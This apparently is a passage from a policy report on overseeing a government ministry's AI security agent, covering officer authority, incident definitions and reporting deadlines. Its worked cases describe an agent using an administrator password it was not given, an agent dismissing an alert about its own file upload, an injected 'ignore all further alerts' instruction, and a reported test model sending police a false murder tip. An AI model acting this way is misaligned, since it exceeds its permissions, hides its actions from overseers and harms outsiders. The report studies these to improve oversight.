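Australia has moved towards this kind of division. Its agencies must appoint a Chief AI Officer to lead strategy and an accountable official to implement the policy.

### One official with several posts

OMB lets an agency's chief information officer also serve as its Chief AI Officer if they have significant expertise in AI. In a small agency this may be the only sensible choice, because nobody else knows enough about AI. Combining the roles also saves time when a decision needs both AI and IT approval.

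However, combining posts can remove a check without anyone noticing. If the ministry's head of IT is also its CISO and AI nodal officer, the same person may request the agent's connection, review its security and give final approval, while the file still shows three signatures.

Under European data protection law, organisations may give their data protection officer other duties as long as these don't create a conflict of interest. In February 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a conflict can exist if the officer's other role involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. By the same reasoning, the person who decides what the ministry's agent may do should not also check whether those permissions are safe.

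An official with several posts may also have little time for each. A joint secretary who can spare two hours a week for AI in a ministry with 30 AI systems has four minutes a week for each system. That is enough to forward a warning but far too little to read an agent's logs, so the officer would depend on the project team's account of its own work.

### The officer who cannot switch the agent off

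At 11 p.m., the duty analyst sees the agent disconnecting healthy laptops and calls the AI nodal officer. The officer agrees that something is wrong but has no authority over the network, and the head of IT does not answer until 9 a.m. The ministry identifies the fault immediately but cannot act for ten hours because the people who know about it lack the authority to stop the agent. Even under the signed rule, the agent can disconnect up to 50 laptops in that time.

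The simplest remedy is to let the analyst on duty stop the agent and require a senior officer's approval to restart it. A mistaken stop is usually easier to repair than a night of unnecessary disconnections. Managers would have to accept some false alarms, because an analyst reprimanded for one will probably wait longer next time.

If the ministry switched the agent off, its analysts would have to leave most alerts unchecked, and an attacker might want to provoke a shutdown. The ministry should therefore have separate controls for separate abilities. If one system ranks alerts and another carries out disconnections, the analyst can turn off the second and keep the rankings while colleagues investigate.

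Someone must also be reachable during holidays and transfers, so the ministry could give the emergency power to a post on the duty roster instead of a named joint secretary. A named senior officer would still answer for how analysts use the power.

### When a contractor runs the agent

The problem becomes harder if a supplier runs the agent and only its employees can stop it. The nodal officer's authority then depends on being able to reach those employees, including at night. The supplier may also be reluctant to report a fault for fear of losing the contract.

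A ministry remains accountable when it hires a contractor. OMB's rules cover AI that others use on an agency's behalf. In India, CERT-In's 2025 audit guidelines leave ultimate accountability for cyber risk with the audited organisation, according to Mondaq. A minister who blamed the supplier for an outage would still have to explain why the ministry could not intervene.

The contract could require the supplier to stop the agent within, say, 15 minutes of a call from the duty analyst, to report faults and to hand over logs. A better safeguard is a control that the ministry holds itself. If the ministry issues the credentials the agent uses on its network, an analyst can cancel them without the supplier's permission. Someone should test this before an emergency, because a forgotten second account could leave the agent connected.

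### Whether appointing an officer improves security

Governments can easily count appointments. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in September 2024 that agencies had met all 13 AI management and staffing requirements it examined from the 2023 executive order on AI. The requirements included setting up a council to coordinate agencies' use of AI. This is good evidence that officials carried out instructions, but it does not show that agencies' AI systems became safer.

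A post can also exist for years without clear authority. In 2016 GAO found that 13 of 24 major federal agencies had not fully defined their CISO's role as the 2014 security law required. Some had not given the CISO a role in making sure that staff periodically tested security controls. CISOs also told GAO that competition between security and operational priorities limited their authority. Agencies may have fixed many of these gaps since. But the gaps arose even though a statute required the role, which is a reason to be cautious about newer AI posts that are based only on a memorandum.

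A 2023 survey by data protection authorities across Europe found similar weaknesses among data protection officers. Some lacked resources, had conflicting duties or did not report to top management. The survey did not establish whether organisations with stronger officers leaked less data.

A 2013 study by Juhee Kwon, Jackie Rees Ulmer and Tawei Wang found that companies with an IT executive in the top management team were less likely to report security breaches. Seniority may help an executive win money for security or delay an unsafe project. It is equally possible that companies that already took security seriously promoted their IT executives. The study also covered IT executives in general and predates the current AI posts, so it only modestly supports appointing a senior AI officer.

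Nobody appears to have shown that Chief AI Officers or AI nodal officers reduce security incidents. The effect is difficult to study in the US because every agency had to have an officer by the same date, leaving no similar agencies without one for comparison. Agencies have to tell OMB when the post falls vacant, so researchers with access to those notices could compare incidents before, during and after a vacancy. Even that comparison could mislead, because an agency in turmoil may lose its Chief AI Officer and its best security staff at the same time.

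The number of reported incidents is a poor measure of a designated officer's effectiveness. Suppose a ministry has 40 AI security incidents a year and notices and reports 10 of them. A new officer prevents 10 incidents a year and helps staff notice and report half of the remaining 30. Reported incidents rise from 10 to 15, although actual incidents have fallen by a quarter. A minister who looked only at the reports might conclude that the appointment had failed.

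The ministry can learn more from a drill. On an ordinary night, a manager could tell the duty analyst that the agent is misbehaving and measure how long it takes to disable the agent's power to disconnect machines. The drill might show that this takes four hours because three officials each believe another has the authority, a fault that the ministry's list of appointments would not reveal.

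## What counts as a reportable AI incident

After the duty analyst stops the agent, someone has to decide whether the ministry must tell anyone outside it. That depends on how an incident is defined. Some definitions require harm, some require only that harm was possible, and others cover any unauthorized access by a person or program. The same events can therefore count as an incident under one definition and an ordinary fault under another.

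### Harm, possible harm and unauthorised access

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published definitions in 2024 under which an AI incident requires actual harm. An event or situation that could plausibly lead to the same harm but has not done so is an AI hazard.

*AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025) defines a near miss as an event that could have led to an AI incident. A near miss is narrower than a hazard because it requires an event. For example, an agent with too many permissions is a hazard even when it does nothing wrong.

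| Term | What it covers | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber incident (India's 2013 rules for CERT-In) | A real or suspected event that breaks a security policy and results in unauthorised access, disruption of a service, unauthorised use of a computer or unauthorised changes to data | Unauthorised access or disruption |
| AI incident (OECD) | The development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment | Harm done |
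| AI security incident | An AI system is attacked, leaks data or acts outside its permission in a way that harms or endangers security | Harm done or possible |
| Serious incident (EU AI Act) | An incident or malfunction of an AI system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | Serious harm done, or a breach of rights |
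| Near miss | An event that could have led to an incident | Harm possible |
| Vulnerability | A weakness that someone could exploit | None, because the weakness exists before anyone uses it |

The Indian definition includes suspected events, and the security policy in question can be implicit, so an event can count as an incident even if the ministry never wrote the relevant rule down.

Under the EU AI Act, a disruption to infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible to be reportable, so a week-long outage that ends with every system restored might not qualify. The reporting duty also applies mainly to high-risk systems, and a European ministry's AI agent might not be one because the Act excludes components used only for cybersecurity from that category.

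### What CERT-In lists and what IIT Madras proposes

CERT-In's 2022 Directions list 20 kinds of incident that organisations must report. The last covers attacks, and malicious or suspicious activities, that affect systems, software or applications related to AI and machine learning. This fits an attack on the ministry's agent much better than a mistake by the agent. But the agent's own actions could fall under other entries, including unauthorised access to systems or data, data breaches and data leaks, which do not mention an attacker.

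The agency's November 2026 audit guidelines sort AI systems into four levels of risk. According to Aryan, the factors include the severity of an incident, how independently the system makes decisions, how sensitive and exposed the data is, and whether it can be recovered. The guidelines' reporting rule covers all AI-related security incidents, however minor, though an analyst could use the same factors to judge which matter most.

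Raju and Ravindran, of the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, argue that CERT-In's rules are insufficient because AI also causes harm that is not a conventional cyber threat. They propose a national AI incident database under an independent ombudsman, but the proposal has no legal force.

They would have each incident described by the event that set it off, the part of the AI system involved and the principle it violated, such as fairness or security. Their definition lists nine kinds of harm:

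- physical injury or harm to health
- financial and economic loss
- damage to reputation or public trust
- psychological harm
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- threats to national security
- violations of constitutional rights or legal obligations
- environmental harm
- "AI-enabled harms or cyber incidents"

The last category makes the definition much broader than the OECD's. It includes malfunctions, failures and unforeseen behaviour. Because the definition treats a malfunction as both a cause and an outcome, every malfunction counts as an incident. The category also includes security vulnerabilities, which can exist for years without anything happening. The paper's glossary has a different list of six groups, one of which includes both unauthorised access and physical injury. Officials would need the ombudsman to settle on one list before they could classify an incident.

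The proposal also names eight places where an incident can originate, including training data, models, computing hardware and the people who use the system. Combined with the nine harms, these give 72 combinations, not counting the choice of principle. Researchers could learn a lot from records sorted this way. But a duty analyst often does not know at first whether the data, the model or a setting caused the problem, so a form sent on the first night needs an "unknown" box.

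The paper includes a reporting form and separates the initial report from the verified record, which it calls an "AI incident note". The note would contain the incident's facts, severity, effects, timeline and current status, the people or organisations affected, and the first steps taken to limit the damage. A separate response note would record how the organisation investigated and recovered. Separating the initial report from the verified record is sensible because the first report will often be wrong.

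Developers and deployers of high-risk public AI systems would have to report incidents, as would organisations that use AI in their daily work. Citizens and others could report voluntarily, and software would collect further cases from news articles, legal documents and existing databases.

### Five cases at the ministry

The definitions give very different results when applied to the ministry's agent:

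| Case | Cyber incident in India | AI security incident | OECD | EU serious incident | IIT Madras proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions reach the agent but cause no loss | Probably, as an attack affecting AI | Yes, if they endangered security | Hazard | No | Near miss |
| The agent isolates the wrong server | If it broke a security policy | If it exceeded its permission | Incident if the outage caused harm | Only if the harm was serious | Incident |
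| The agent uses a credential it was not given | Yes | Yes | Hazard | No | Incident |
| An official pastes a confidential file into a chatbot | Yes, as a data leak | Arguable | Incident if it violated someone's rights | Unlikely | Probably an incident |
| The supplier's model has a fault | Not until it leads to unauthorised access or disruption | Not until it leads to a leak or a forbidden action | Hazard until it causes harm | Only if the harm was serious | Incident |

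Suppose an attacker types an instruction to ignore all further alerts into the username box of a login page. The agent reads the text in a log but still ranks the alerts correctly. Nobody has gained access, so the 2013 definition fits poorly, but the 2022 list includes malicious activity that affects AI systems. It is debatable whether the text "affected" an agent that ignored it. The ministry can report the attempt only if someone finds it. An analyst who reads the agent's summary will not see a failed instruction, so the ministry would need software that searches incoming text for likely instructions and saves any it finds.

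When an agent wrongly isolates the server that runs the benefits website, the public notices first, and the help desk may record it as an ordinary outage. Whether it is a security incident depends largely on the officer's signed rule. If the rule allows the agent to disconnect only laptops, the agent has exceeded its permission. If the rule lists the server among those the agent may take offline at night, the agent has made a mistake within its permission, and the outage may not be a security incident. Someone has to compare the help desk's record with the agent's log to find out which case applies.

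An agent's unauthorised use of credentials is the clearest case under Indian rules and one of the hardest to detect. Suppose the agent cannot open the payroll server's logs, finds an administrator's password in an old script and logs in with it to finish its work. It has gained unauthorised access whatever its purpose, even if it damages nothing and finds a real intruder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models similarly working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee.

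The payroll server's log shows only that a valid account logged in with the correct password. The administrator might notice a login made while they were asleep, but few people check. The security team could set up an automatic warning that triggers when an account other than the agent's own logs in from the agent's machine.

An official who pastes a confidential file into a chatbot has leaked data even though the chatbot worked as its maker intended, so the case fits the older cyber rules better than some of the AI definitions. The European definition requires an incident or malfunction of the AI system, and here there may be neither. The OECD definition includes harm from the "use" of AI, but a leaked draft on road tolls, for example, may not cause any of the harms it lists. The IIT Madras proposal comes closer to covering this case because it includes users and their understanding of AI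 as a possible origin of incidents.

If an official pastes sensitive text into an AI tool, an upload filter or security sensor may catch it, as sensors reportedly did at CISA. Otherwise, only the official will know. If the ministry punishes every such mistake, it will probably hear about few of them.

A fault in the supplier's model may show no sign. For example, an update could make the model rank alerts from older mail servers slightly too low. CIO&Leader's *AI Governance*, an article for Indian technology executives, opens with a similar scene at a company where an AI system's approval rates and risk scores have shifted overnight without an outage or alarm. When the chief information officer asks whether this is a reportable incident, nobody in the room knows.

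Analysts at the ministry might find such a fault through sample review, but the supplier is better placed to see it because it can compare many customers. The supplier may still miss it. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth break-in by its models, and the company noticed it only while gathering records to share with METR, an outside evaluator.

Raju and Ravindran want contracts to define who is responsible for what when an incident occurs. For the ministry, the most useful clause would require the supplier to disclose faults found at other customers, without naming them. The EU's AI Act covers part of this by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but a slightly wrong ranking would rarely count as serious.

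### A false murder tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026, during a test Anthropic was running, an AI model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a real killing. The police were not using the model and had no part in the test.

Anthropic had tasked Claude Haiku 4.5 with "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). On 18 July the model reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect information about open homicide cases. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) puts the time at about 11:30 p.m.

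The model filled in the tip form and submitted it. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). It said it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page did not describe the killer. It also asked the police to get in touch.

Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But Bot Mutiny reports that the company acknowledged the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Whoever wrote them had apparently not considered that submitting a form could do harm even if it was free and needed no account.

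The police learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). They then searched the website's records and found the tip marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The department said that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families", and that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Police officials also met Anthropic representatives, according to Rosenberg's *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026).

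Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny. The headline of TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder* instead applies the word to the AI's behaviour. The full delay was 81 days. Novaknown, citing the local television station 6abc, reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September. If that date is right, the tip went unnoticed for 72 days and Anthropic took another nine to tell the police. A reporting deadline that starts at detection would have applied only to those nine days.

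In its report of 9 October, Anthropic grouped the Philadelphia tip with other cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Fortune reports that in one of these cases a model submitted forms to an unnamed government website instead of stopping before submission. Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than its models' earlier break-ins. It notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It also turned off live internet access for its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour, according to Bot Mutiny.

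Anthropic is probably right about the harm done, since no investigator acted on the tip. But a police spam filter, which Anthropic did not control, prevented the harm. Without it, detectives might have spent days looking for a witness who did not exist.

Most of the definitions fit the case badly. It looks like a hazard in the OECD's terms, and it falls well short of a serious incident under the EU's AI Act. The model did not gain unauthorised access, because anyone can fill in the form. The model may not even have acted outside its permission, given what the instructions left out. Only the IIT Madras definition plainly covers the case, because it has categories for misinformation and unforeseen behaviour.

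A duty on public bodies to report incidents with their own AI would not have helped, because the police had no AI system to report on. They also had no reason to suspect that AI had written the tip. Raju and Ravindran note that even people who use an AI-driven service often do not realise it uses AI, and outsiders know even less. The police could have used Raju and Ravindran's voluntary reporting channel, but only if they had known what had happened. Whoever runs the AI therefore has to be responsible for looking for and reporting incidents that harm outsiders.

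Anthropic did not name the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Withholding the names is reasonable while the weaknesses remain, but it makes it hard for other public bodies with similar forms to tell whether they face the same problem.

### How broad the definition should be

According to CIO&Leader, the Indian government deliberately left "AI incident reporting" undefined in its AI Governance Guidelines, because an event that is critical in banking may be routine in retail. A single rule could flood regulators with trivial reports or discourage companies from using AI. The article also warns that regulators increasingly see under-reporting as a governance failure. Without a definition, organisations have to guess which events to report, and two ministries may reach different decisions about the same event.

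Suppose that in one year the ministry's agent reads 3,000 planted instructions that fail, isolates 60 machines by mistake and 12 times uses a credential it was not given. A definition that includes all of these would produce 3,072 reports. At half an hour each, they would take 1,536 hours, most of one employee's working year. The 12 reports about credentials would also be easy to miss among the 3,000 about failed instructions.

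A definition that requires serious harm avoids this problem but leaves warning signs unreported. If each unauthorised use of a credential has a one-in-50 chance of causing serious harm, there is a 78% chance that none of the year's 12 uses will. The ministry would then have none to report, and CERT-In could easily conclude that the agent was safe. On average, the agent would misuse credentials for about four years before one case caused enough harm to be reportable.

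These figures are invented, and different ones would change the balance. A narrow definition loses less if near misses rarely resemble the events that do serious harm. The failed instructions are probably near misses of this kind, because a skilled attacker may use a method quite different from the crude attempts that fill the logs.

Narrow definitions are fairer when failure to report is a crime, as it can be under section 70B. An official facing a year in prison should be able to tell in advance what the law requires. "Could plausibly have caused harm" is a poor standard because careful analysts are much more likely to disagree about that than about whether the agent logged in with somebody else's password.

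The legal duty to report could depend on facts an analyst can observe, even when nobody has been harmed. A ministry would report to CERT-In each case of unauthorised access, each leak of protected data and each action an AI system takes beyond its permissions. It could also send a periodic count of failed attacks, with full details of any new method. It could keep its own record of mistakes the system makes within its permissions and tell the supplier about them, reporting to CERT-In only those that interrupted a public service.

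Defining a reportable incident as an agent exceeding its authority has a weakness, because the ministry sets that authority. An agent that may disconnect any machine on the network can hardly exceed its authority, so a ministry that gives its agent more freedom would have fewer incidents to report.

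## Reporting deadlines, and whether reporting improves security

A complete reporting rule specifies who must report an incident, which authority receives the report, which event starts the reporting period, how long that period lasts, what the report must contain and what happens if nobody sends it. The length of the period is the easiest part to compare, but the starting event can matter just as much.

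### Six hours in India

Under CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022), government bodies and companies must report an incident to the agency within six hours. The six hours start when they notice the incident or when someone, including an outsider, tells them about it. Hunton notes that before 2022 they only had to report "within a reasonable time".

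CERT-In's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) On Cyber Security Directions of 28.04.2022* says that an organisation can send the facts it has and add the rest later. The FAQ also appears to limit the six-hour deadline to four groups of incident: severe attacks on public information infrastructure, data breaches and leaks, large-scale or frequent intrusions, and incidents that affect people's safety. The Directions contain no such limit, and CERT-In notes that the FAQ is not a legal document. A cautious ministry would therefore apply the deadline to all 20 kinds of incident listed in the Directions.

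A ministry cannot hand this duty to a contractor. CERT-In says any organisation that notices an incident must report it, even if a contract requires confidentiality. The agency also promises to use the criminal penalty "reasonably and on occasions when the non-compliance is deliberate". This should reassure officials who narrowly miss the deadline, but the promise appears only in the FAQ.

CERT-In repeated the six-hour deadline in two guidance documents in 2026. Walia (2026) summarises the May blueprint in *CERT-In's AI Cybersecurity Blueprint*, and Aryan describes the November audit guidelines. Narayanan and colleagues write more cautiously that the deadline covers AI-related cybersecurity incidents "where applicable". A mistake by the ministry's agent that involves no attack, leak or unauthorised access may therefore have no binding reporting deadline.

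### Deadlines in the United States, the EU and China

US federal agencies have one hour to report an incident to CISA, the agency that defends their networks. The hour starts when the reporting agency's central security or IT team identifies the incident, so a regional office could wait two days to pass on a problem without making its agency late. For a "major" incident, such as one likely to harm national security, the agency must also notify Congress within seven days of having a reasonable basis to conclude that it happened.

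Companies that run critical infrastructure will have a separate reporting duty under a 2022 law known as CIRCIA, but the detailed rule is overdue. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that the rule's deadline slipped from October 2025 to May 2026. The next target was September 2026, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) says the final rule had still not appeared on 4 September.

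In the EU, several reporting duties can apply to one event. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, covers central government bodies, except those working in areas such as defence, national security and law enforcement. The bodies it covers must report "significant" incidents, which are those that cause or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires a report when personal data leak. Article 73 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents.

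China's national reporting measures took effect on 1 November 2025. They apply only to incidents that officials grade as "relatively major" or worse, and they give government bodies less time to report than they give most companies.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Starting event | First report | Later reports | If nobody reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2022 Directions | Government bodies and companies to CERT-In | Noticing the incident or hearing of it | 6 hours | Missing details within a reasonable time | Up to a year in prison, a fine or both, though it is unclear whether this applies to a ministry |
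| US federal agencies, all incidents | Agency to CISA | Its central security or IT team identifies the incident | 1 hour | Updates as facts emerge | Pressure from OMB, inspectors general and Congress |
| US federal agencies, major incidents | Agency to Congress | A reasonable basis to conclude that one has occurred | 7 days | Further details as the agency learns them | The same |
| US critical infrastructure (rule not final in early September 2026) | Operators to CISA | Reasonable belief that a substantial incident has occurred | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | Updates | CISA can issue a subpoena |
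| EU, NIS2 | Covered bodies to a national response team or authority | Becoming aware of a significant incident | 24 hours | Fuller report at 72 hours, final report a month after that | Fines for companies; each country decides whether to fine public bodies |
| EU, GDPR | Whoever controls the data to a data protection authority | Becoming aware of a personal data breach | 72 hours | Missing details in stages | Fines, with national rules for public bodies |
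| EU, AI Act Article 73 | Developers of high-risk AI to a market surveillance authority | Linking the system to a serious incident, with a limit counted from awareness | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | A complete report after an initial one | National penalties |
| China, 2025 measures | Central government bodies to their own department's cyberspace office | Discovering an incident of sufficient severity | 2 hours; 1 for critical infrastructure; 4 for most others | Final report within 30 days of dealing with the incident | Penalties, lighter for those who took precautions and reported |

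The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, so Article 73 will have little to apply to before December 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed a separate law that would create one website for filing several of these reports, extend the GDPR deadline to 96 hours, and limit that deadline to breaches that put people at high risk. The current 72-hour deadline stands unless the proposal becomes law.

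### One leak, hour by hour

Suppose the ministry's agent has been posting questions about a faulty program on an outside support site, using an old account that nobody closed, and attaching internal files. At 2:10 a.m. on Wednesday, monitoring software flags a large upload. The agent reads the alert, recognises the upload as its own and closes the alert as harmless.

At 9:30 a.m. an analyst who is checking a sample of closed alerts finds this one odd. By 11 a.m. she knows that 340 files have left the network. At 3 p.m. a colleague confirms that some are confidential and that one lists the home addresses of 2,300 staff. The ministry could count its deadlines from any of these four moments:

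| Possible starting event | India, 6 hours | NIS2 early warning, 24 hours | NIS2 fuller report and GDPR, 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent closes the alert, 2:10 a.m. Wednesday | 8:10 a.m. Wednesday | 2:10 a.m. Thursday | 2:10 a.m. Saturday |
| The analyst becomes suspicious, 9:30 a.m. | 3:30 p.m. Wednesday | 9:30 a.m. Thursday | 9:30 a.m. Saturday |
| She confirms that files have left, 11 a.m. | 5 p.m. Wednesday | 11 a.m. Thursday | 11 a.m. Saturday |
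| A colleague identifies the data, 3 p.m. | 9 p.m. Wednesday | 3 p.m. Thursday | 3 p.m. Saturday |

The first and last moments are almost 13 hours apart, which is more than twice the Indian deadline but less than a fifth of the 72-hour deadline. An unclear starting event therefore matters much more when the deadline is short.

In India, 9:30 a.m. is the safest starting point that a person could act on, because the definition of a cyber incident includes suspected events. The report would then be due at 3:30 p.m., half an hour after the ministry learned what was in the files. The analyst could report at 11:30 that files had left through the agent's account, the ministry had closed it and staff were still identifying the contents. CERT-In also expects logs with the report, so a colleague would have to export them that afternoon. The list of affected staff could follow on Thursday.

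The 2:10 a.m. reading is more troubling because the Directions do not define "noticing" and the ministry has given the job of reading alerts to its agent. If the agent's reading counts as noticing, the ministry missed its deadline before anyone came to work. But if only a person can notice an incident, a ministry gets more time to report when its staff read fewer alerts. CERT-In could settle this by adding an answer to its FAQ. Under the existing answer on long-undetected incidents, the six hours still start when the organisation notices the incident, and organisations need reasonable controls to detect such incidents.

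A ministry in an EU country would probably count the deadline from 11 a.m. European data protection authorities consider an organisation aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that one has occurred, and they allow a short investigation first. The European Commission uses a similar test under NIS2 for cloud companies and some other digital businesses. For a ministry, the starting time depends on national law and the national authority's practice.

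If the leak is significant enough for NIS2, this ministry would send an early warning by 11 a.m. on Thursday, stating whether it suspected an unlawful or malicious act and whether the leak could affect other countries. By 11 a.m. on Saturday, it would send a first assessment of the severity and effects. It would also have to tell the data protection authority about the staff addresses by 11 a.m. on Saturday, or by 3 p.m. that day if the deadline runs from when someone identified them. The weekend does not extend either deadline. The final NIS2 report would be due a month after the first assessment. Article 73 would probably require no report, since the agent is unlikely to count as high-risk.

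The supplier could also notice the leak before the ministry does. If its engineers see the uploads at 10 a.m. on Monday, CERT-In's FAQ gives the supplier its own deadline of 4 p.m. that day. The ministry's six hours start only when the supplier tells it about the leak. The GDPR requires a supplier that handles data for someone else to report a breach to that customer "without undue delay", but it doesn't set a limit in hours, so the ministry should put one in the contract.

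### What disclosure laws have changed

The best evidence on the effects of reporting comes from US state laws that make organisations tell people when their personal data leak. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti studied these laws in a paper published in 2011, using identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. States had passed their laws in different years, so the researchers could compare changes in identity theft between states that already had a law and states that did not. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

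The true effect could be larger. People who receive a breach notice are more likely to check their accounts and complain about what they find, so a disclosure law may increase complaints even while it prevents thefts. The effect could also be smaller if states that passed a law early were improving in other ways.

Later research suggests that the effect is real but modest and depends on the law. Fabio Bisogni and Hadi Asghari (2020) studied the years 2005 to 2017 and found that disclosure laws slightly reduced identity theft. They also found that the apparent link between breaches and thefts in a state was mostly due to the state's size. Aniket Kesari (2022) compared each state with a weighted mix of other states and found that the effect varied with a law's provisions, differing between laws that merely required a notice to consumers and those with stronger enforcement.

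These studies are weak evidence for the duties in the table above. Someone who learns that their data have leaked can freeze their credit or change a password, but a report to CERT-In about a leaked network plan helps only if CERT-In or another ministry acts on it. The studies measured identity theft, while a ministry also worries about spying and outages. No published study appears to have tested whether a six-hour deadline leads to fewer or smaller incidents than a 72-hour one.

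India's government told Parliament that CERT-In had recorded 48,285 incidents at government organisations in 2021 and 192,439 in 2022, the year the Directions took effect. The national total fell slightly over the same period. Public bodies may have reported more because of the new duty, attackers may have shifted to government targets, or CERT-In may have found more incidents itself, but the figures do not separate these causes.

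### Late, missing and incomplete reports

Public bodies often fail to produce the records that reporting depends on. In 2014 GAO, the US federal audit office, examined a sample of incidents at 24 major federal agencies and estimated that they had not completely documented their response in about 65% of cases. In 2022 GAO found similar problems at the US defence department, which had experienced more than 12,000 cyber incidents since 2015. The department's reporting system often contained incomplete information, and officials could not always show that they had told the right leaders about critical incidents.

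Neither report includes a count of incidents that were never reported. Counting them would require an independent list of incidents to compare with the reported ones, for instance from forensic examinations of randomly chosen networks. Few governments would agree to such examinations or publish the results.

A public body can meet its reporting deadline and still report an attack long after it began. Attackers got into the UK Electoral Commission's systems in August 2021, and the commission identified the attack in October 2022. It reported the breach to the data protection regulator within 72 hours, as the law required, but by then the attackers had had access to copies of the electoral registers for 14 months. The commission told the public ten months later, in August 2023. A six-hour deadline would have brought the report to the regulator forward by less than three days.

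### Confidential reporting in aviation

Supporters of incident reporting often point to aviation. Since 1976 the US space agency NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send it confidential accounts of errors and near misses. NASA removes names and identifying details, and experienced aviation staff read the reports and warn airlines or the regulator about hazards.

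The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), pays for the system but has NASA run it, because pilots would be less candid with an agency that can suspend their licences. The FAA also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received about two million reports.

This is good evidence that people report their mistakes when it is safe to do so, but weaker evidence that the reports prevented crashes, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. NASA warns that the reports cannot show how common a problem is, since people choose whether to send them.

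Government security differs from aviation in two ways that affect reporting. An official may never learn that an AI agent has copied a file, while a pilot who descends to the wrong altitude usually finds out within minutes. Attackers could also use a report that describes a ministry's unrepaired weakness, whereas no opponent studies aviation reports to cause the next crash. Those who receive security reports therefore have to warn others without revealing too much, which slows them down.

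Aviation's practice of sharing incident reports may transfer well to government use of AI. Thousands of pilots fly the same model of aircraft, so one pilot's report can help all of them. Likewise, if 30 ministries use the same AI model, a strange failure at one is a warning to the other 29. A ministry could also copy aviation's protection for people who report, on a small scale, by letting officials report their own chatbot leaks to someone who has no part in discipline or promotion.

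### Rushed reports and repeated forms

Critics of short deadlines argue that they produce poor reports. In the first six hours, responders may not know what happened, and a wrong guess can mislead readers. To be safe, responders may also report anything that looks suspicious. When the GDPR's 72-hour deadline was new, the UK's data protection regulator received about 500 calls a week about breaches. In roughly a third of them, the caller decided after a discussion that the breach did not need to be reported. The regulator also complained of incomplete reports.

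Staged reporting addresses much of this objection. NIS2 separates the warning, which can be short, from the analysis, which takes longer. India permits the same thing less explicitly, through the FAQ. The first report could contain only what other organisations can use immediately, such as the address the files were sent to and the account that sent them, with any unknowns marked. But a wrong address could lead other ministries to block a harmless service, so CERT-In would have to check the address before passing it on.

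Overlapping duties are a more practical complaint, because the people who write the reports are often also repairing the damage. *Frontier AI Risk Defence*, an article on Mondaq by the law firm Khaitan & Co, lists CERT-In, sector regulators, data protection law, the police and contracts as possible sources of duties after one Indian incident, and concludes that the timelines "effectively collapse into a single response window". Indian insurers, for example, must report to both their regulator and CERT-In, according to Narayanan and colleagues. In the United States, a 2023 government review counted 45 federal requirements for reporting cyber incidents, which 22 agencies administered.

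Four reports at 90 minutes each would take the ministry six hours, a fifth of the 30 hours its five analysts together spend on alerts each day, and the work would come while they were also handling the incident. A single form, such as the one the European Commission has proposed, would remove much of the repetition. Until governments provide one, the ministry can ask someone outside the response team to write the reports from a shared record of events. Khaitan & Co recommends naming technical, legal and regulatory contacts in advance and rehearsing with them.

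Some duplicate reporting is harder to remove because agencies need different details. A data protection authority needs to know whose addresses leaked, while CERT-In needs to know how the leak happened. Sending both agencies the full report would expose the staff list to more people than necessary.

### Penalties and candour

The objection to penalties is that they punish organisations that find and report their own failures, while those that find nothing go unpunished. Stefan Laube and Rainer Böhme (2016) built an economic model of penalties for not reporting a breach. In the model, an authority can inspect organisations but cannot tell whether one that did not report a breach hid it or never knew about it. A high penalty therefore also punishes organisations that did not know. Even with optimistic assumptions about how much reporting helps, Laube and Böhme found it difficult to set a penalty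 at which a reporting law does more good than harm.

The same problem exists inside a ministry. Suppose an official who reports their own chatbot leak loses a month's pay, while one who hides it loses a year's pay if anyone finds out. Hiding the leak costs the official less on average if the chance of discovery is below one in 12, or about 8%. Doubling both penalties doesn't change that figure. If the ministry stops punishing honest reports, reporting is the better choice as long as there is any chance of discovery.

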